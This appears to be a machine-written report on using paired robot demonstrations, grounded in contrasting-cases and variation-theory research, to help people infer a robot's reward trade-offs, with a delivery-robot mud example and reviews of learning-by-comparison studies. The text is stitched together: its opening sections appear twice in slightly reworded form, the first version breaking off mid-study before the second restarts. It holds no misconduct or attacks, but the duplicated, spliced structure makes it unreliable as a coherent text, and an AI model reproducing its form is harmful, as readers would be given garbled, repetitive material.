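# Contrasting cases and variation theory as a basis for paired robot demonstrations

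## How a robot's trade-offs appear in its behavior

Contrasting cases are examples that a teacher groups together so that learners who compare them notice features they would otherwise miss. According to variation theory, a theory of learning from education research, people come to notice a feature by seeing it vary while other things stay the same. Researchers have tested both ideas mainly on students. But a person who wants to correct a robot is also a learner, because they must first work out what the robot is trading off against what. Paired demonstrations, in which the person compares two examples of the robot's behavior that differ in one respect, may help.

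In this report, the observer is the person who watches the robot to learn what it values and may then correct it. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through in one run of a task. A setting is one layout of the task, such as a map with a given start, goal and obstacles.

### A delivery robot and its reward

Designers often give a robot a reward, a number that scores each possible trajectory, and a planning program then looks for the trajectory with the highest score. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a robot that carries packages over ground with patches of mud. Each step costs it 1 and each patch of mud costs it 3:

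reward = (−1 × steps taken) + (−3 × patches of mud crossed)

(Their robot also earns 3.5 for recharging its battery, which makes no difference to anything below.)

The reward features are the things counted in the reward, here steps and patches of mud, and their weights are −1 and −3. Many robot rewards are also weighted sums of features, though the features may be harder to measure than steps. For a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, they might include the distance to a laptop and the tilt of the cup.

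The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Here it is three steps to one patch of mud, so the robot will accept a detour of up to three extra steps to avoid one patch. The robot's behavior depends only on this rate. Doubling both weights, to −2 and −6, doubles every trajectory's score but leaves the best trajectory unchanged, so an observer could not distinguish the two rewards by watching the robot.

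### What one trajectory leaves open

Suppose a patch of mud lies on the direct route to the goal, and the way around it is two steps longer. The penalty is 3 for crossing the mud and 2 for the extra steps, so the robot goes around. An observer who does not know the weights can conclude that the penalty for a patch of mud is equivalent to at least two steps, but cannot tell whether it is two and a half, three, or fifty.

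The table shows what the robot would do in three settings under four possible exchange rates. In the last setting it must either cross all three patches or go around all three.

| Cost of one patch, in steps | One patch, detour of 2 steps | One patch, detour of 4 steps | Three patches, detour of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | through | through | through |
| 2.5 | around | through | through |
| 3 (the true rate) | around | through | around |
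| 10 | around | around | around |

The robot's behavior in the first setting rules out only the top row. An observer who stops there may well conclude that the robot will take almost any detour to avoid mud. Lee and colleagues make this point about their own example, and suggest that a good next demonstration would show the robot going straight through mud where such an observer would expect a long detour. The second setting does this, and shows that mud counts for at most four steps, which rules out the bottom row. Rates of 2.5 and 3 both remain possible, and they predict different behavior only in the third setting.

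All this reasoning depends on comparing what the robot did with an alternative trajectory it could have taken, called the foil. A two-step detour is informative because a shorter, muddier route existed. An observer who never notices that route will see the detour as an ordinary path and learn nothing from it about how the robot weighs mud against distance.

Knowing which features the robot weighs also helps an observer infer its trade-offs. A path that avoids mud may also happen to avoid a slope, and then the observer cannot tell which one the robot was avoiding. Lee and colleagues told participants which features mattered, so they had to infer only the weights. Someone who meets a delivery robot on the pavement would have to infer the features as well.

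### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behavior to reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds good behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as recovering a reward function from behavior that is optimal under it. In outline, the method follows the steps done by hand in the table: taking the candidate rewards, working out what each would have led the robot to do, and dropping those that do not fit its behavior.

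Observed behavior usually leaves a range of possible trade-offs. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behavior cannot identify a single reward. First, a reward that gives every action the same score fits any behavior, because it makes all behavior optimal. Second, rescaling a reward has no observable effect. Third, the same behavior may be optimal under two rewards that differ in more than scale, as it is for 2.5 and 3 in the first two settings. An observer can tolerate the ambiguity from rescaling, but the third kind is a problem that only more or better-chosen examples will reduce.

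How far the ambiguity about the robot's reward needs reducing depends on what the observer wants to know. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that there is often no need to identify a reward uniquely, because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome. For example, the delivery robot moves up, down, left or right on a square grid, so any detour between two fixed points adds an even number of steps. An observer who knows that the robot counts a patch of mud as equal to somewhere between two and four steps can therefore predict every choice about a single patch, but starts to make mistakes when there are rows of patches.

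Lee and colleagues assume that people reason in a roughly similar way, drawing on work in cognitive science that treats everyday judgments about other people's aims as a kind of inverse planning. The standard algorithm takes the robot's trajectory, changes one action, lets the robot continue as well as it can from there, and repeats this for every action at every point along the path. Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone thinks like that. People more likely consider a few whole routes, each of which would make sense for a robot with a purpose they could understand. The case for paired demonstrations depends only on the weaker assumption that observers revise their idea of the robot's priorities when they compare what it did with what it could have done.

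The robot's makers could publish the weights for mud and steps, since it is easy to understand that crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps. But Lee and colleagues suspect that people would struggle to predict behavior from numbers when there are many features, or when features are as hard to define as aggressiveness in driving. They cite an earlier study suggesting that people understand a robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. So demonstrations are probably useful even when the weights are public.

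### Why the observer needs the exchange rate

Knowing only that the robot dislikes mud is enough for some predictions. In an online study by Lee and colleagues, 212 people watched demonstrations in three simple game-like tasks, then predicted the robot's best path in settings they had not seen. The researchers had sorted these tests by difficulty. A test counted as hard if few of the rewards consistent with the sign of each weight (whether each feature is good or bad) led to the correct path. People got 86 percent of the easy tests right and 40 percent of the hard ones. The hard tests were, roughly, those that require knowing the exchange rate as well as the sign.

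An observer who thinks the robot would go to any length to avoid mud may also try to correct it by teaching it to tolerate mud, which it already does. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem as a gap between what a robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examines that gap in 20 papers on people teaching robots. Teachers mostly cannot see the robot's internal state, so they judge what it has learned by how it behaves. When a system gave no sign of its progress, they tended to repeat demonstrations the robot did not need. Scripted gazes and gestures persuaded some teachers that a robot was learning when it was not. Both errors are plausible, though the selection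 of papers is small and the analysis preliminary.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found something similar in people's corrections. Sixty people supervised a robot arm placing colored shapes in matching holes, and could grab the arm whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. The arm was set to succeed in 75 percent of trials for some people and 25 percent for others. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the less successful arm and give unnecessary ones to the more successful one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A correction, or the lack of one, is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the robot was about to make a mistake.

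In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) tested whether it helps to show people what a robot has learned. They had 26 people teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. In one of two conditions, people saw five sample trajectories from the robot's current policy after each round of teaching, with a proportionate mix of successes and failures.

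## How a robot's trade-offs appear in its behavior

Contrasting cases are examples that a teacher puts together so that comparing them brings out features a learner would otherwise miss. According to variation theory, a theory of learning from education research, people come to notice a feature by seeing it vary while other things stay the same. Researchers have tested both ideas mainly on students, but a person who wants to correct a robot must also learn, first, what the robot is trading off against what. Paired demonstrations, in which the person compares two examples of the robot's behavior that differ in one respect, could help.

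The observer is the person who watches the robot to learn what it values and may then correct it. A trajectory is the sequence of the robot's states and actions in one run of a task. A setting is one layout of the task, such as a map with a given start, goal and obstacles.

### A delivery robot and its reward

Designers often give a robot a reward, a number that scores each possible trajectory, and a planning program then looks for the trajectory with the highest score. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a robot that carries packages over ground with patches of mud. Each step costs it 1 and each patch of mud costs it 3:

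reward = (−1 × steps taken) + (−3 × patches of mud crossed)

(Their robot also earns 3.5 for recharging its battery, which makes no difference to anything below.)

Steps and patches of mud are the reward features, the things counted in the reward, and −1 and −3 are their weights. Many robot rewards are also weighted sums of features, though the features may be harder to count than steps. For a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, they might include the distance to a laptop and the tilt of the cup.

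The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Here it is three steps to one patch of mud, so the robot will accept a detour of up to three extra steps to avoid one patch. Its behavior depends on this ratio, not on the size of the weights. Doubling both weights, to −2 and −6, doubles every trajectory's score but doesn't change which trajectory is best, so an observer can't tell the two rewards apart by watching the robot.

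### What one trajectory leaves open

Suppose the direct route to the goal crosses a patch of mud, and the route around it is two steps longer. Crossing the mud adds a penalty of 3 and going around adds a penalty of 2, so the robot goes around. An observer who does not know the weights can conclude that the penalty for a patch of mud is at least that of two steps, but cannot tell whether it equals that of three steps or fifty.

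The table shows what the robot would do in three settings under four possible exchange rates. In the last setting, the robot must either cross all three patches or go around all three.

| Cost of one patch, in steps | One patch, detour of 2 steps | One patch, detour of 4 steps | Three patches, detour of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | through | through | through |
| 2.5 | around | through | through |
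| 3 (the true rate) | around | through | around |
| 10 | around | around | around |

Watching the robot in the first setting rules out only the top row. An observer who stops there may well conclude that the robot will take almost any detour to avoid mud. Lee and colleagues make this point about their own example and suggest next showing the robot going straight through mud where such an observer would expect a long detour. The second setting does this. It shows that the robot treats mud as equivalent to at most four steps, which rules out the bottom row. Rates of 2.5 and 3 both remain possible, and only the third setting distinguishes between them.

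This reasoning depends on comparing the robot's path with one it did not take, called the foil. A two-step detour is informative because a shorter, muddier route existed. An observer who never notices that route will see the detour as an ordinary path and learn nothing about how the robot weighs mud against distance.

Observers can also infer a robot's trade-offs more easily when they know which features it weighs. If a path goes around both mud and a slope, an observer cannot tell which one the robot was avoiding. Lee and colleagues told participants which features counted, so they only had to infer the weights, but someone who meets a delivery robot on the pavement does not have this information.

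### Inferring a reward from behavior

Researchers call inferring a reward from behavior inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward and finds good behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to extract a reward function from behavior that is optimal under it. The method is roughly the one worked through by hand in the table: take each candidate reward, work out what the robot would have done under it, and drop the rewards that do not fit the robot's behavior.

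Observing a robot's behavior usually narrows its possible trade-off rates to a range. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behavior cannot identify a single reward. First, a reward that gives every action the same score makes all behavior optimal, so it fits anything. Second, rescaling a reward has no observable effect. Third, the same behavior may be optimal under two rewards that differ by more than scale, as with rates of 2.5 and 3 in the first two settings. An observer can ignore rescaling, but the third ambiguity is a problem that only more or better-chosen examples will reduce.

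How precisely an observer needs to identify a robot's reward depends on what they want to know. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that there is often no need to identify a reward uniquely, because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome. For example, the delivery robot moves up, down, left or right on a square grid, so any detour between two fixed points adds an even number of steps. An observer who knows that the robot treats crossing a patch of mud as equivalent to between two and four extra steps can therefore predict every choice about a single patch. That observer starts to make mistakes when the robot faces rows of patches.

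Lee and colleagues assume that people infer a robot's priorities in roughly the way the standard algorithm does, drawing on work in cognitive science that treats everyday judgments about other people's aims as a kind of inverse planning. The algorithm takes the robot's trajectory, changes one action, lets the robot carry on as well as it can from there, and repeats this for every action at every point along the path. Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone thinks in this much detail. People more likely consider a few whole routes, each of which would make sense under some reward. The case for paired demonstrations depends only on the weaker assumption that observers revise their idea of the robot's priorities when they compare what it did with what it could have done.

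Demonstrations are probably useful even when a robot's makers publish its weights. A simple trade-off, such as crossing mud being as bad as taking three steps, is easy to understand. But Lee and colleagues suspect that people would struggle to predict behavior from numbers when there are many features, or features as hard to define as aggressiveness in driving. They cite an earlier study suggesting that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

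### Why the observer needs the exchange rate

Knowing that mud is bad for the robot's reward is enough for some predictions, and an online study by Lee and colleagues suggests where it stops being enough. After watching demonstrations in three simple game-like tasks, 212 people predicted the robot's best path in settings they had not seen. The researchers sorted these tests by difficulty using an imaginary observer who knows only whether each feature is good or bad. A test was hard if few of the rewards this observer would still consider possible led to the correct path. People got 86 percent of the easy tests right and 40 percent of the hard ones. The hard tests were roughly those that require knowing the exchange rate between features.

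An observer who thinks the robot would go to any length to avoid mud may also try to correct it by teaching it to tolerate mud, which it already does. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as a gap between what a robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examines this gap in 20 papers on people teaching robots. Teachers generally cannot see a robot's internal state, so they judge what it has learned by how it behaves. When a system showed no sign of its progress, they tended to give redundant demonstrations. Scripted gazes and movements persuaded some teachers that a robot was learning when it was not. The selection is small and the analysis preliminary, but both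 errors are plausible.

People also misjudge when to step in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that was placing colored shapes in matching holes. They could take hold of the arm whenever they saw fit. For some of them the researchers had programmed the arm to succeed in 75 percent of trials, for others in only 25 percent. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the bad robot and to give the good one corrections it did not need. (The researchers had predicted the opposite.)

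Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tested whether it helps to show people what a robot has learned. They had 26 people teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. One group saw five sample trajectories after each round of teaching, with the robot's successes and failures in proportion. The other group saw none until the end. Everyone in the first group taught the robot to reach a goal from every starting position, but four people in the second group never did. The first group was also better at predicting what the robot would do.

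Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, got a less encouraging result. Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug by guiding it with their hands. They knew all four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. The arm's earlier training had left one of these poorly specified. People were asked for new demonstrations in three ways: after watching the arm carry out one run of its learned reward, with a sentence naming the neglected feature, or with no guidance. After watching the run, they often misidentified what needed teaching, and the reward learned from their demonstrations was no better than with no guidance. Naming the feature helped, but largely because the researchers then knew how to weight the new demonstrations. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer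 significant.

The two results may be compatible. A failure in the grid task is easy to see because the robot does not reach its destination. The arm's fault is in how it balances four aims as it moves, and a single run is not enough to determine that balance, just as a single detour is not enough to determine how strongly a robot avoids mud. This explanation is a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways.

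Feedback to teachers can also be a score instead of a demonstration. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle. Those who got a score comparing what they had meant to teach with what the robot had learned taught it 10.5 of 13 concepts on average, while those without feedback taught it 8.9. However, those who got the score did not report understanding the robot's learning any better.

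### From minimal pairs to an argument

Linguists isolate differences in sound that matter by using minimal pairs, which are two words that differ in one sound and mean different things, such as "sip" and "zip." Since the rest of the word is the same, the change in meaning must come from the change from *s* to *z*, and the linguist can conclude that English treats these as separate sounds. "Sip" alone could not establish that, and neither could "sip" and "zebra," because they differ in more than one sound.

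For a robot, a minimal pair is two examples that differ in only one chosen respect. The first two settings in the table are a minimal pair. The start, the goal and the patch of mud stay where they are, but in the second setting a wall lengthens the way around from two steps to four, and the robot switches from going around the mud to going through it. An observer who sees both can tell that the exchange rate is between two and four.

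Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, apply the same logic with the robot as the learner. A person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the point of the correction. So they replay the arm's motion unchanged and let the person move the objects instead. In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, but the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of their learning programs could tell which object to avoid from corrections to the arm. One program came close to the right answer from edits that moved the laptop away, while the others did less well. The researchers made the edits themselves and the learner was a neural network, so the result is about the information in the examples, not what a human observer would notice.

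Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, proposed bringing variation theory and research on analogy to bear on how people learn about robots. Before teaching a robot, they argue, a person benefits from learning how it currently behaves, and structured variation should make that easier. Applied to trade-offs in a reward, the argument for paired demonstrations has four premises:

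1. People grasp a principle best from controlled contrasts, in which one thing changes and the rest stays put. The evidence for this comes mostly from teaching students, and a robot's exchange rate is an odd sort of school subject.

2. A pair of examples can isolate a trade-off in a reward. This is less obvious than it sounds. Only ratios of weights affect behavior, so an observer can learn the cost of mud only relative to something else, and when the robot leaves the mud for the long way around, its count of steps and its count of patches change together.

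3. Someone, or some algorithm, can find such pairs, and observers can see the difference between the two examples. Booth and colleagues cite work in which people could not say which of two robot behaviors they preferred because the change was imperceptible.

4. What observers learn from the pairs carries over to new settings. Even a perfect reasoner who had seen only the pair with the wall could not say what the robot would do about three patches and an eight-step detour, so this premise depends partly on which pairs the observer gets to see.

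## Contrasting cases: what people learn by comparing examples

The argument for paired demonstrations assumes that people learn a principle well by comparing carefully chosen examples, or contrasting cases. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) traces contrasting cases to theories of perceptual learning from the 1950s and 1960s, notably those of Eleanor and James Gibson. These theories held that people get better at perceiving by noticing distinctions they used to miss.

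In one early experiment, adults learned names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, one group spent 12 minutes copying the letters, another spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other, and a third did neither. The group that copied the letters took as long to learn the names as the group that had never seen the letters. The group that contrasted the letters learned the names significantly faster, presumably because they had noticed what distinguishes one letter from another, such as the length of a stroke or the degree of a curve.

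Schwartz and Bransford illustrate contrasting cases with scissors. Anyone can understand a sentence about a dressmaker cutting cloth with scissors. But someone who has compared dressmaker's shears with barber's shears, nail scissors, cuticle scissors and children's scissors also knows that the dressmaker's shears are heavy and have one finger hole larger than the other. The larger hole takes two or three fingers, which steadies the cut. The five kinds of scissors are contrasting cases but not minimal pairs, since any two of them differ in several ways.

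### Lining up two examples

The best-known account of how people compare things is structure mapping, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. In this account, people first align two things by matching each part of one with the part that plays the same role in the other. For example, they match a bicycle's pedals with a tricycle's pedals. People prefer to match whole systems of relations, such as chains of cause and effect, over parts that merely look alike.

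After aligning the two cases, the person can drop the details that differ and keep the common structure, or schema. A schema is easier to apply to a new case because it leaves out the details of the old ones. The person can also fill in gaps by inferring that something true of one case is probably true of the other if it belongs to the shared structure.

Alignment also affects which differences people notice. A bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle has three, and people have to match wheels with wheels to see this difference. Psychologists call it an alignable difference. A bicycle's gears are a nonalignable difference because a tricycle usually has nothing that corresponds to them. In one memory test, alignable differences were better recall cues than nonalignable ones, which suggests that people had taken in more of the information that corresponded across the two items.

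If this is right, two demonstrations of the delivery robot on the same map should be easy to compare. The observer can match the start and the mud in one with those in the other, so the wall that lengthens the detour in only one of them should stand out. With unrelated maps, the observer would have to work out which parts correspond. This is a prediction from the theory, and the evidence for the theory comes from other material.

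In *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) describe an experiment in which four-year-olds learned the made-up word "blicket." Some children saw one hat called a blicket, and others saw two, a baseball cap and a fedora. Those who saw two were more likely to call a sombrero a blicket than to call an igloo one, even though the igloo resembled the hats in shape and color. Those who saw only one were still unsure what the word meant. Seeing two hats apparently let children work out that a blicket is something to wear on the head.

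In everyday analogies, people use something familiar to understand something new. Gentner and her colleagues use the term analogical encoding for comparing two examples while both are still new, so that each helps explain the other. Both examples are often new to someone watching an unfamiliar robot.

### Two stories with one solution

The classic experiments on comparison use a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they combine to full strength only there. About 10 percent of people think of this unaided. The figure rises to about 30 percent among people who first read a story about a general who captures a fort by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once.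 Most readers of the story don't see that it is relevant.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to get more out of a single story, by having people summarize it or by stating the underlying principle for them. This had little success. They did better with two stories, such as the general's and one about a fire chief, when they asked people to describe how the two were alike. Alfieri and colleagues calculate an effect of d = 0.65 for the experiment they include, which had 51 people comparing stories and 94 in other conditions. (The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

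People's written descriptions give some evidence about why comparing helped. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that Gick and Holyoak sorted the descriptions into three levels by how many key aspects of the solution people had listed as similarities. The better the description, the more likely its writer was to solve the tumor problem. This fits the idea that people form a schema and then apply it, but the same pattern would appear if quicker thinkers did better at both tasks.

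Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson applied the method to business negotiation in 2003. Their students read short cases illustrating a negotiating strategy and had to work out the strategy themselves by comparing the cases. One strategy common in this research is the contingent contract, in which two parties who disagree about the future agree on terms that depend on what happens. In experiments of this kind, after studying the cases, people negotiate face to face over something unrelated to them. Those who compared two cases have been two to three times as likely to use the strategy as those who analyzed the same cases one at a time.

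However, the benefit is not reliable. Alfieri and colleagues put the effect at 0.58 in one of the 2003 experiments and 0.07 in another. The wording of the task may be one reason, since there is some evidence from these experiments that asking about specific aspects of the cases works better than just telling people to compare them.

### Comparing cases before a lecture

Schwartz and Bransford wanted to know whether comparing cases would prepare students to learn from a lecture. Their cases were simplified designs and data from classic experiments on memory. In one, six people had listed what happens on a visit to the doctor. The students had to find and graph the important patterns. They might notice, for example, that five of the six people mentioned reading a magazine while only one mentioned following the nurse. The lecture would then explain why people remember the most typical events.

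In the first experiment, 21 undergraduates analyzed the cases for four concepts and read a summary of the cases for four others, with the patterns already picked out. They all then heard the same lecture on all eight concepts. A week later, they answered true-or-false questions about the concepts and got 93 percent right, regardless of how they had prepared. But when they had to predict the results of an experiment they had not seen, they mostly used the concepts whose cases they had analyzed.

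A true-or-false test would have shown no benefit. Similarly, asking an observer whether the robot avoids mud would not show whether they know the exchange rate.

The second experiment used a more demanding reading task. For one set of concepts, eighteen graduate students analyzed cases and read a chapter. For the other set, they read and summarized a chapter. The students estimated that the two tasks took about the same time, and they picked up about three of the four concepts in each. They still made more predictions from the concepts whose cases they had analyzed. When students had missed a concept in their analysis, they still had a 44 percent chance of using it in the prediction task, compared with 11 percent when they had left a concept out of a summary. Schwartz and Bransford's explanation is that analyzing cases had taught the students enough distinctions to pick up related ones from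 the chapter.

Comparing cases was not enough on its own. In the third experiment, students who analyzed the cases twice and got no lecture made less accurate predictions than students who analyzed them once and then heard a lecture. Novices can find a pattern in the cases but often lack a theory that would explain it. The classes were small, but this matters less in the first two experiments, which each compared the same students under both treatments.

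### Two solutions to one equation

School algebra is closer to the robot's situation. A student solving 3(x + 2) = 6 can start by multiplying out the bracket to get 3x + 6 = 6, which is what most teachers teach, or by dividing both sides by 3 to get x + 2 = 2, which is quicker. The problem stays the same and the method varies, much as the delivery robot may take two different routes from the same start to the same goal.

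*The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) reviews a decade of experiments with such material. Rittle-Johnson and Star published the first in 2007. In it, 70 seventh-graders worked in pairs over three lessons. Some pairs saw the two solutions side by side and answered questions comparing them, while others saw the same solutions one at a time. The students who compared solutions became better at solving equations and more flexible in choosing a method than the others, but they understood the underlying concepts no better. Alfieri and colleagues estimate the average effect at 0.25, with a margin of error that includes zero.

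A 2009 experiment got a different result with students who knew less. Most of its 236 students had little experience of solving equations. Those who had not tried any algebra on the pretest learned more from seeing the solutions one at a time. When asked to compare, they got through less of the material and seemed overwhelmed. Students who had tried some algebra did better by comparing, as before. The effect of comparing depended on whether students already knew one of the two methods, not on their general ability in mathematics.

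Slowing down solved most of the problem. In a 2012 follow-up, 198 students with little experience of equations got fewer examples and an extra half hour, and comparing then made both beginners and non-beginners more flexible. The researchers also tried teaching one method on the first day and leaving the comparison until the second, which they expected to suit beginners, but the students taught this way learned the least.

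People watching a robot may have less of this difficulty, since a detour around mud is easier to understand than unfamiliar algebra. But when a robot arm is trading off four or five features, a newcomer could easily be as lost as the students who had never solved an equation.

Comparison has also proved hard to bring into ordinary teaching. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues wrote a year's worth of comparison materials for algebra classes and tested them in a randomized trial. Teachers used the materials much less than expected, and their students learned no more than those in other classes. Students learned more procedures where teachers used the materials more, although those teachers may have differed in other ways.

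### The evidence from 57 experiments

Alfieri and colleagues combined 57 experiments containing 336 statistical tests of learning by comparison against other ways of learning. The average effect was 0.50 across tests and 0.60 across experiments. The effects varied a lot, and they attribute about 60 percent of the variation between experiments to real differences and the rest to chance. They examined 15 features of the studies as possible causes, and the table gives the averages for 11 of them.

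| What differed between studies | Average effect of comparing (d) | How far it held up |
|---|---|---|
| What the other group did | same cases one after another 0.37; ordinary teaching 0.49; no study 0.69; included an unrelated case 0.82; one case only 0.92 | Most tests used the same cases one after another |
| What learners looked for | similarities 0.68; both 0.28; differences −0.19 | Consistent, but "differences" rests on seven tests |
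| When learners were told the principle | afterward 1.18; never 0.47; beforehand 0.37 | Consistent, but "afterward" rests on 29 tests |
| Kind of material | perceptual 0.72; conceptual 0.54; procedural 0.40 | Only perceptual and procedural clearly differed |
| Time of the test | immediately 0.57; later that day 0.44; another day 0.22 | Consistent |
| Detail in the cases | rich 0.60; minimal 0.34 | Disappeared outside mathematics |
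| Subject | science 0.72; mathematics 0.23; other 0.66 | Disappeared in short studies |
| Kind of test | near transfer 0.52; far transfer 0.34 | Reversed in mathematics |
| Length of study | under an hour 0.58; longer 0.66 | Hard to separate from setting |
| Age | children 0.94; adolescents 0.34; adults 0.53 | Not significant; few studies of adolescents |
| Where published | leading journals 0.59; other journals 0.73; conferences 0.28 | Few conference papers |

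(Near transfer means using what one has learned as it stands, and far transfer means having to adapt it.)

The other four features made no significant difference. Comparing helped about equally in classrooms and laboratories, and for beginners and experienced learners. It also made little difference whether the instructions pointed learners to particular details, or whether learners were given a list of a case's key features. The result on experience seems to conflict with the 2009 algebra experiment, but the experience categories were broad and did not separate learners who already knew one of the two things being compared from those who knew neither.

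The most relevant average effect for paired demonstrations is probably 0.37, from studies in which both groups saw the same cases but only one group compared them. The larger averages mix the benefit of comparing with the benefit of seeing more examples. This effect is modest, and the effect on tests taken another day was less than half of the effect on immediate tests. That is a concern because someone who works alongside a robot needs to remember what it values beyond the day of the demonstration.

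Being told the principle after comparing examples may help people retain what they learn, but the evidence is thin. In tests of this sequence, the effect was no smaller on a later day (1.60) than immediately (1.07), and the difference was not significant. Alfieri and colleagues suggest that the conclusions people draw from a comparison are tentative, and that people forget them unless something confirms them. They also say that all the tests in this group come from Schwartz and Bransford's paper, although their list of studies marks some conditions in two other papers the same way.

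### Similarities or differences

In the meta-analysis, learners who looked only for differences did worse than those who did not compare at all (−0.19). This seems to count against minimal pairs, because people are supposed to learn from a minimal pair by noticing a difference.

This figure is less reliable than it looks. All seven tests come from the 2009 algebra experiment, in which students who knew no algebra did badly when they compared solutions. They may have done badly because they were overwhelmed, not because they were looking for differences. Alfieri and colleagues' sorting of studies is also debatable. They put Schwartz and Bransford's three experiments, with effects between 1.46 and 1.77, under "similarities," although the students' task was to find contrasts in sets of data. Moving those experiments to "differences" would almost certainly make the average for that category positive.

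Alfieri and colleagues do not conclude that differences are unhelpful in general. They point out that most of the studies used cases that shared a single principle. A general attacking a fort and a doctor treating a tumor differ in almost every respect, but none of those differences matters to the solution, so asking people to list them would only distract them. But a teacher can also choose cases whose difference is what learners need to learn, as with the two ways of solving an equation. Alfieri and colleagues also note that most of the studies did not test whether learners could tell two concepts or procedures apart, the task for which looking for differences would be most likely to help.

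They advise starting with similarities even when the aim is to teach a difference. A biology teacher who wants students to distinguish plants from fungi might first ask what a cactus and yeast have in common. Students who look for shared features have to align the two, and will notice differences as they do so. Ference Marton, who developed variation theory, disagrees and thinks people have to notice a difference before they can notice a sameness.

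The meta-analysis supports comparing examples more than it supports minimal pairs. Gick and Holyoak's stories are nearly the opposite of a minimal pair, because they share a principle and differ in almost everything else. To show that minimal pairs are better, an experiment would need to have everyone compare examples, but give some people pairs that differ in one respect and others pairs that differ in several. None of the 15 features in the meta-analysis measures how many differences a pair has. The closest is the amount of detail in the cases. Cases without irrelevant detail did no better than rich ones, and did worse in mathematics.

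According to structure mapping, minimal pairs are easy to align, so the difference between them should be easy to see. But the two examples also share many features unrelated to the principle. An observer who sees the robot twice on the same map might draw a conclusion about that map, or about mud near the goal, instead of about mud and distance in general. Two maps that look nothing alike but show the same exchange rate between mud and distance would make this mistake less likely, though they would be harder to compare. This is an inference from the theory, and none of these experiments tested it.

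### Explanations and help with comparing

The figure of 1.18 for explaining the principle afterward mostly shows how much comparing cases helps people who are about to get an explanation. In Schwartz and Bransford's first two experiments, students got the same kind of explanation whether or not they had analyzed the cases, so the figure does not show that explaining afterward is better than explaining first.

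*Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments on teaching physics to adolescents that tested the timing more directly. In the first, with 128 students, some learned the relevant ideas before working on problems and others afterward. The researchers concluded that telling students the ideas first can stop them from learning the deeper structure of a physical phenomenon, so that they fail to recognize it elsewhere. If the same holds for robot demonstrations, telling observers at the start that one patch of mud counts as much as three steps could make them less inclined to study the demonstrations. But an exchange rate is much simpler than most physics, so there may be little structure left to discover.

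Students in studies like this have to invent an explanation or a formula themselves, and the evidence on whether that is worth the effort is mixed. In *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning* (Roelle and Berthold, 2016), 80 eighth-graders either compared cases themselves or checked comparisons that someone else had made. Some also had to invent an explanation for what they found. Among students who did not have to invent one, those who checked ready-made comparisons learned more from the lesson that followed than those who made their own. Among students who made their own comparisons, inventing helped those who had found only one similarity or difference, and if anything slightly hindered those who had found them all.

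Wedde, Busse and Bosse (2024), in *Comparing contrasting cases in problem-solving first activities*, found a similar benefit from help among 149 student teachers, who listened to recordings of two lessons, one with successful classroom management and one with less successful. Some received categories for comparing the lessons, and others had to make up their own. Those who received categories wrote better analyses and found the material less taxing. This shows that providing categories helps people compare, but better analyses do not always mean better learning.

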